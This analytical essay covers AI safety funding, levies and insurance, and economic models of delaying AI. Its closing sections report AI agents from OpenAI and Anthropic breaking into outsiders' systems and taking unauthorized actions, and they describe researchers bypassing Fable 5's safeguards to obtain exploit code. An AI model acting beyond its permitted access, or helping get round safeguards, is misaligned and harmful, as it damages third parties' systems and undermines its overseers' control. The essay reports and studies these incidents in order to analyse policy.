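The foundation has since begun to pay out money, though much less than it pledged. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Only part of that sum counts towards the $25 billion, because it also covers jobs and community programmes. By June, Zaremba's programme was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report (钛媒体, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*). These totals cover all its programmes, so it is unclear how much resilience projects have received.

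Very little of the foundation's earlier giving went to safety. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports, citing a tax filing obtained by the New York Times, that the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Observer reports that $40.5 million of this went to 208 community nonprofits. In 2024 the foundation gave $7.6 million, including about $2 million for AI safety research.

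The same filing valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so $1 billion is about 0.6% of its wealth. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It also has good reasons to start slowly, because it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and a funder that increases its giving more than twentyfold in a year may well waste a lot of money. Still, at $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to fulfil its pledge, even if every dollar counted toward it.

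The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion is all in OpenAI shares or rights to them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, the shares could lose much of their value just when people needed the money for repairs. A fund meant for resilience should hold some assets whose value doesn't depend on AI going well.

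### Companies and other donors

OpenAI the company made a separate $1 billion commitment in September 2026 to help defenders of essential services against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the commitment as subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. A water utility that gets $100,000 worth of access may benefit a great deal, but providing it could cost OpenAI much less. The same is true of the usage credits Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing.

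Companies' spending on their own safety work is harder to find. Zaremba writes that they invest "substantial resources" in the safety of their models, but gives no figure. It isn't obvious what such a figure should include. For example, an accountant could count the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack as either safety spending or an ordinary operating cost.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at over $10 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has been a larger source of funding. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and said it expected to spend about $40 million on them. That figure was planned spending and excludes the organisation's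 other AI grants.

### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute has one of the larger public budgets. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, plans to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Inflation will reduce what the £60 million can buy each year, while the models the institute tests become more capable.

It also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK AI Security Institute now says the first round awarded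 over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Researchers usually receive such awards in instalments.

The American government spends far less on its equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In instructions attached to the 2026 budget, Congress gave at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, of which up to $10 million may go to CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from House members who want more money for NIST, describes the $10 million as allocated, although Congress set it as a maximum.

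The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The stated aims of the increase are to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and help the United States dominate its competitors, so some of the money may do little for safety even if Congress approves it. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that for the price of one F-35A fighter jet, the government could properly anticipate and respond to new AI developments that affect national security. It wants Congress to increase CAISI's budget and the administration to move existing funds to CAISI in the meantime.

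In the European Union, the AI Office enforces the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in testing models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That amount does not include the cost of the office's own staff.

### Comparing the total with AI investment

| Source | Sum | Status | Whose figure |
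|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, health and resilience | $25 billion | Pledge with no date | The foundation |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $1 billion | Approved by December 2026, partly paid | Apparently the foundation, through the press |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | Over $130 million | Grants being finalised in June 2026 | The foundation |
| OpenAI, cyberdefence | $1 billion | Commitment, mostly of services | The company |
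| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | Planned budget | DSIT |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Awarded | The UK institute |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Maximum set by Congress | Congress |
| EU AI Office, outside testing | About €9 million | Invitation to bid | European Commission |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Raised since 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | About $40 million | Planned in February 2025 | Coefficient Giving |

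Without the foundation's two larger sums and OpenAI's services, the total is a little over $300 million. This figure is crude because it mixes yearly budgets with single grants and may count the UK institute's contribution to the Alignment Project twice. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The safety total would cover about two and a half days of that cash burn, and it is about a thousandth of the 1% of GDP that Jones suggested.

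The gap is so large that correcting the double counting would hardly change it. But the gap doesn't show how much safety spending would be enough. AI companies spend heavily on chips and data centres, while a team studying how agents fail may need only salaries and access to a model. If a company builds a second data centre to serve more customers, its investment may double without doubling the risk. The safety total also omits companies' own safety work and the ordinary public health and cybersecurity budgets that pay for many of the defences that would limit AI harms.

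### Which risks get the research

In March 2026, Taylor listed three areas for the OpenAI Foundation's resilience work: children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. By June, Zaremba had added cybersecurity. Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing between the two announcements, though neither man gives that as the reason for the change. A funder that can add a subject within three months is well placed to respond to new harms. Zaremba also wants biological defences, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, that work against any pathogen, including one nobody had anticipated.

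Accidents among interacting agents get less attention. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or no papers on multi-agent safety and concluded that the companies had little incentive to study it. A company gains customers by making its own agent reliable, but it has little reason to pay for research on preventing an insulin shortage caused by five companies' agents together, because most of the benefit would go to the other four. Companies may have done more since 2024, and some of their work is unpublished, but public funders still have a good reason to start with this subject.

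Another gap is research on how criminals actually use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that little is known about this, and Zaremba's cybersecurity plans are mostly about helping defenders. A study of attackers might interview convicted fraudsters, or ask the firms that clean up after break-ins to record whether AI was used. AI companies' logs would help, but they don't cover open-weight models. Without better evidence, a funder could spend millions on defences against sophisticated AI malware when most victims are losing money to scam emails that AI has improved.

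### A third of the development budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

The proposal has remained an appeal. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires companies to spend a fixed share on safety. The best-known company promise of this kind came earlier, in July 2023, when OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the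 share of its total computing power devoted to this work would have shrunk as it bought more, because the promise didn't cover later purchases.

A fixed share is easy to understand, and safety spending would grow with development. But the amount would depend on the size of the budget, and nobody would have to measure the risk. At one third, a company that spends $10 billion on video generators would owe $3.3 billion for safety, while one that spends $30 million on a dangerous biology model would owe $10 million.

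The company's accountants would decide what counts as safety, and they could include work the company wanted to do anyway. A Chinese tax break gives some idea of how large this problem could be. It lowered taxes for firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that about a quarter of the research spending firms reported was other expenses relabeled as research. An outside auditor with a published list of what qualifies could reduce the problem, but work that improves both safety and sales would still be hard to classify.

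### Levies and matched funds

With a levy, a government collects money from AI companies and an independent body decides how to spend it. A levy of 0.5% of revenue on a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than the UK institute's budget. The United States has charged oil companies a few cents a barrel for a fund that pays to clean up spills when the polluter is unknown or can't pay. An AI fund could likewise help people harmed by an AI agent that nobody can trace.

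The tax authority would measure revenue, and a regulator could charge riskier companies a higher rate. That rate would need to be based on outside tests, because basing it on the incidents companies report would penalize honest reporting. Companies could still reduce their bills by selling AI in a larger software package and attributing most of the price to the other software. A levy on the computing power used in training would avoid that, but it would encourage companies to improve their models in other ways. Politicians could also divert the money to unrelated spending, as they can with any fund that builds up in quiet years.

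With matching, the government adds public money to what private donors give. This can attract new donors, and a panel of experts can judge the risks and choose the projects. But if the government matches every donation equally, donors effectively decide where public money goes. Companies might also overstate the value of services they donate. If a government matched OpenAI's $1 billion cyberdefence commitment, for example, it would pay $1 billion in cash to match services that may have cost far less to provide. The government would do better to match only cash, and to offer two pounds for each pound given to a neglected subject such as multi-agent accidents.

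### Insurance premiums

Insurers already charge according to risk. A government could require AI developers and large users to insure against the harm they do to others, and let insurers measure the risk. Suppose a company pays $2 million a year to insure agents that schedule hospital appointments, and the insurer will lower the premium to $1.2 million if the company installs an automatic shutdown and keeps complete logs. If those controls cost $300,000 a year, the company saves $500,000 a year. The controls would also limit the damage from accidents that neither the company nor the insurer had predicted.

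A company could game this by hiding near misses from its insurer, or by running risky agents through a subsidiary with few assets. A more basic problem is that insurers set prices from past claims, and few claims exist for new kinds of AI harm. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Compulsory cover might then be unavailable, or so expensive that requiring it would amount to a ban.

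The insurance scheme for American nuclear power offers a partial solution. Operators carry private insurance up to a limit, and if an accident costs more, they all have to contribute. Under such a scheme, AI companies would have a reason to care about one another's safety, but also a reason to keep new competitors out. No insurance scheme can pay anyone after human extinction.

### A reserve for risks without a name

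None of these methods ensures that anyone will study a harm that is on no list, so a funder would still need to keep part of its budget unassigned. A panel could make small grants within days of a strange finding and larger ones if the first results were worrying. Unspent money would carry over to the next year, so that officials wouldn't spend it just to avoid returning it.

A fund could set the size of its reserve according to the share of serious incidents that fitted none of its research programmes. Suppose it starts with a 10% reserve, and investigators later find that 6 of the year's 30 serious incidents fitted no programme. It could then raise the reserve towards 20%, giving more weight to the incidents that did more damage. The investigators should not work for the programmes they are judging, because a programme manager could claim that almost any incident belonged under an existing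 heading. Researchers could also misuse the reserve by describing their favourite project as an anomaly, so the panel could ask them to show the unexpected result and say what finding would make them stop.

### Taking money from the companies under study

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and some of the researchers it helps fund may study its models. OpenAI says its money will not influence which projects are chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and the UK institute oversees the selection. This arrangement is much better than letting a company pick its own critics. A researcher who wants another grant might still hesitate to embarrass a donor, but the fund could survive without OpenAI's money.

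Evidence from medicine gives good reason to worry that company funding biases research. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those with company sponsors were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. AI safety research could have the same bias, although it may not, since many people join the field because they are worried about AI.

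Private philanthropy isn't fully independent either. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, also invested in that round. So did Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another donor to the fund. These investments don't show that any grant was biased, and without these donors the field would have had much less money. Governments also have their own interests, as the stated purposes of CAISI's increase show.

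A fund can limit a donor's influence by taking money for several years at a time, keeping donors out of grant decisions and guaranteeing researchers the right to publish. It could also cap any one company's share, so that losing a donor would not force the fund to close. Researchers also depend on AI companies for access to the models and to records of how they behave, and Anthropic was able to redact most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A researcher with a public grant would have the same problem, so funders should negotiate access along with the money.

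## What heavy prevention costs and what delay buys

Restricting an AI system may cost a government little money, but people lose whatever benefits the system would have brought them. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on what the delay achieves.

Suppose a country can use a new system for two periods, or wait and use it only in the second. Using it brings a benefit of 10 per period. There is a 10% chance that the system also causes a harm of 80 in each period the harm lasts, and one period of use reveals whether it does. Starting now yields an average of 10 − (10% × 80), or 2, in the first period. If the system proves safe, the country keeps using it and gains another 10, which adds 9 on average. If it proves harmful, the country stops using it. If any harm stops when use does, the expected total is 11. If the harm would continue anyway, as it could if criminals had copied an open-weight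 model, the 10% chance of losing another 80 lowers the expected total to 3.

A country that waits gets nothing in the first period. If researchers find out in that time whether the system is harmful, the country will adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 9. If they learn nothing, the country faces the same gamble, worth 2, one period later.

| | Harm stops with use | Harm persists |
|---|---|---|
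| Start now | 11 | 3 |
| Wait and learn the answer | 9 | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 2 | 2 |

With these numbers, waiting is better only when the harm would persist and people can learn about it without using the system. If the harm would persist, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of learning about it this way is better than one in seven.

If the harm were 150 instead of 80, waiting for an answer would be better than starting now, which would yield only 4 even if the harm ended when use did. If the harm persisted and the country had no safe way to learn about it beforehand, starting would yield −11, and the country would do best never to use the system. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence fits this second case, with a huge, lasting harm and no safe way to learn about it first.

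The country could also begin with a trial at a tenth of full scale. If the harm persists but the trial is certain to reveal it, the total is 8.4, almost as good as learning about the harm without any use. But small trials miss things, and if a tenth of the use gives only a tenth of the chance of noticing the harm, the total is 2.8, slightly worse than starting at full scale. A cautious release is therefore worth much more when somebody is monitoring it well.

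### Two economic models of delay

Economists disagree about slowing AI largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If that disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, so they keep both the technology's output and its damage. People learn simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have switched.

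In this model, a sector should switch when its extra output this year is greater than

μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, η is the chance that a sector using the technology can't switch back, and L is the discounted value of the losses in a sector that can't. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector.

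If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the best plan takes almost 60 years. Faster growth can slow adoption in this model because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. If a stuck sector's damage exceeds its output by 2 units in the first year and the discount rate is 4%, the present value of all future losses is 2 ÷ (4% − 2.6%), or about 143 units, when the technology grows by 2.6% a year. When it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 2 ÷ (4% − 3.8%), or 1,000 units. The longer delay therefore depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, and 60 years should not be read as a forecast. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

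Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early, because they ignore some of the damage to others. They suggest taxing the technology's use more heavily in sectors where firms ignore more of the damage. If that is impractical, a government could temporarily bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors. This would be much narrower than a halt to training, which their model doesn't cover.

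The economist Joshua Gans starts from a different assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, supposes that regulators discover harms only when people use AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. He calls this *learning by doing*, and Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption *lab learning*. If a country can reverse adoption, learning by doing is a reason to start sooner. With a benefit b, a harm d, a probability of harm μ and a weight δ on the second period, starting is worthwhile if

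μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff equation gives a plus. In the two-period example, with both periods weighted equally, the limit on the probability of harm is 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%. A government that ignored the value of learning would start only if the probability was below 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. If the probability is between those figures, a government should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to learn.

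If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by doing gives a government that would otherwise have adopted AI fully a reason to hold back, and it may give one that would have refused AI a reason to allow some use. In the example, suppose the harm persists and the chance of noticing it equals the level of use as a share of full scale. The best first step is then a little over half of full scale, which yields 4.5. That is more than the country would get by starting at full scale or by waiting without learning, but only half of what it would get if it could learn the same thing in a laboratory.

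Neither assumption suits every AI harm. Acemoglu and Lensman leave the study of learning from early adoption to future work. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when what they test behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when AI changes how people behave. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in a laboratory, for example, but clinicians' loss of skill showed up only after months of use. A government deciding whether to delay a system should therefore ask its supporters and opponents which experiment would settle their disagreement, and whether anyone can run it without releasing the system.

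Gans also suggests that a government that invests in limiting harm has less need to learn about it in advance. He wants public money for alternative AI designs too, so that there is something to switch to if the dominant design proves harmful.

### The price of six months

Suppose AI would eventually add 1% to American output and save 10,000 American lives a year through better medicine, and a halt to development delays both benefits by six months. The country loses about $155 billion in output and 5,000 lives, which are worth another $50 billion at $10 million each. On the value-of-life calculation used for research budgets, the halt makes up for this $205 billion loss if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to about 0.994%.

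That is a very small reduction, but a halt achieves even that only if something changes in the meantime. If companies spend the six months buying chips and then train twice as fast, the country will have paid $205 billion without reducing the risk. If only the careful companies stop, the risk may even rise.

A restriction can also do damage before it takes effect. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% once an extension of product liability became possible. Companies may abandon useful work because they fear a rule that never takes effect, and this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the products they would have made.

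### Encryption and nuclear weapons

The American government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s gives some idea of how long controls on technology last. The government feared that the software would hide criminals' messages. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the government controlled exports of the software, proposed compulsory back doors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

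Some of the damage from US export controls on encryption outlasted the controls. To comply with them, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for export. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed the controls, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the weak version. But encryption is mainly a defensive tool, so restricting it was an unusually bad trade-off. It is harder to decide whether to restrict a model that can both find software flaws and exploit them, because it can help defenders as well as attackers.

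Controls on nuclear weapons have lasted much longer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the controls have hardly failed. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise how much they required, including an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They add that weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and gives inspectors something to control, and they see no equivalent for AI.

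Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material. A company needs many of them to train the most capable models, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to monitor them. But someone who copies a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it, and as training gets cheaper, inspectors have to watch more buildings to enforce the same limit. The nuclear case therefore suggests that a chip-based agreement could slow the largest training runs for a time, at great expense, but would do little to control models whose parameters are already public.

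### What the open-weight lag allows

If open-weight developers soon match the best closed models, holding back a closed model gives only temporary protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best capabilities and publicly available ones at "at most a few months". They cite no measurement for this, and the gap probably varies by skill. An open model might match a closed one at finding simple software flaws but remain far behind at planning a long attack.

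Suppose the lag is four months and a company withholds a model for six. For the last two months, criminals can get the same abilities elsewhere while the company's honest customers still wait. The company might also lose its lead to a developer with weaker safeguards. A restriction that also covered open-weight developers could last longer, but it would need the kind of enforcement that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about.

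A four-month delay can still be valuable if defenders are ready to use it. Open-source maintainers would fix about 390 flaws in that time, less than a tenth of the backlog, if they worked at the rate they patched flaws from Project Glasswing between May and November 2026. Paying for more maintainers would make each month of delay more useful, so a government that restricts a model to protect software should pay for the repairs at the same time.

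### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to take a commercial model away from the public. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with strong safeguards. It had also given a few Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

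Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and a second model, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter followed that evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

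The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after a standoff that Cyber Security News (2026) counts as 18 days, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards.

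The suspension probably kept little from attackers. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the test.

The government defended its decision in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing models was CAISI's job and that the letter had needed no review by other departments. Officials may have known of a danger they couldn't discuss, so the case doesn't prove that they overreacted. But the only order they issued cut off every user in the world, although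 they were worried about just one way around the safeguards.

The order also met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary intervention. It was precautionary, it restricted a toolmaker for fear of what others might do, and it avoided the usual review. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out a transparent process for doing so. Such a law could let officials give a company a few days to fix a specific fault, and reserve full suspension for faults that give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic has begun to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would help with this judgement. It would rate how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others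 could discover it.

The suspension may have one lasting benefit for regulators. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau could limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the scheme. A month of testing before release is much less disruptive than a recall, and companies will probably take the scheme more seriously after seeing the suspension.

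### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some AI training that summer after their agents attacked outsiders, though no law required them to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's pause, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes Anthropic's.

| What stopped | How long | What the company changed meanwhile | Had it resumed? |
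|---|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and network controls, wider monitoring, stricter alignment standards | Yes, at a smaller scale |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs | Longer than two weeks | Higher safety and security requirements for the training environment | The large run restarted on 28 August |
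| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning environments, for unreleased models | Several weeks | A classifier to monitor them | Mostly, by 31 August |
| Anthropic's own cyber tests of unreleased models | Briefly | New containment and monitoring measures | Yes |
| Outside cyber tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Until at least late August | New rules for outside testers | Reports conflict |

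ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was lifting its pause on outside tests. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that the company's announcement gave no date for lifting it. On 31 August some of Anthropic's training environments were still closed, pending a manual review or a better classifier.

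The pauses took up staff time as well as training time. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had been moving employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work since early April, and that this work took priority over research where necessary. Some of this work would have happened anyway, since the transfers began months before the pauses.

Supporters of a slowdown can take encouragement from all this, since competition evidently doesn't make all restraint impossible. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, but by August both companies had stopped something voluntarily. OpenAI had also slowed its work on Astra, perhaps the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

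But these pauses were unusually easy to justify. Each company had just learned that its agents were breaking into other people's systems, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. The two companies also paused at around the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. A six-month halt over a danger nobody has seen yet would be much harder to justify. OpenAI paused again in September, but said this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

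On the other reading, short, targeted pauses are enough. The companies knew roughly what had gone wrong, so their engineers could use the pauses for specific repairs while smaller training runs continued. In terms of the two-period example, use had revealed the fault and the companies could still stop the activity that caused it. A general halt to AI development would have cost much more and would not obviously have improved OpenAI's network controls any faster.

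It is less clear whether the repairs were enough. OpenAI paused again within weeks of restarting its large run, which suggests that the summer's work had not fixed the problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added a test that gives a model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether the model goes outside the exercise to find one. But the company says that it still struggles to find the most worrying behaviour before release, and that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

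The pauses are good evidence that companies can stop part of their work for a few weeks to fix a fault they have already seen. They are weak evidence about a long halt, which neither company attempted, or about faults that stay hidden until a model is much more capable. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Outsiders would learn more from the next pause if the company announced at the start which faults it meant to fix, and let an independent evaluator repeat the original incident before work restarted.
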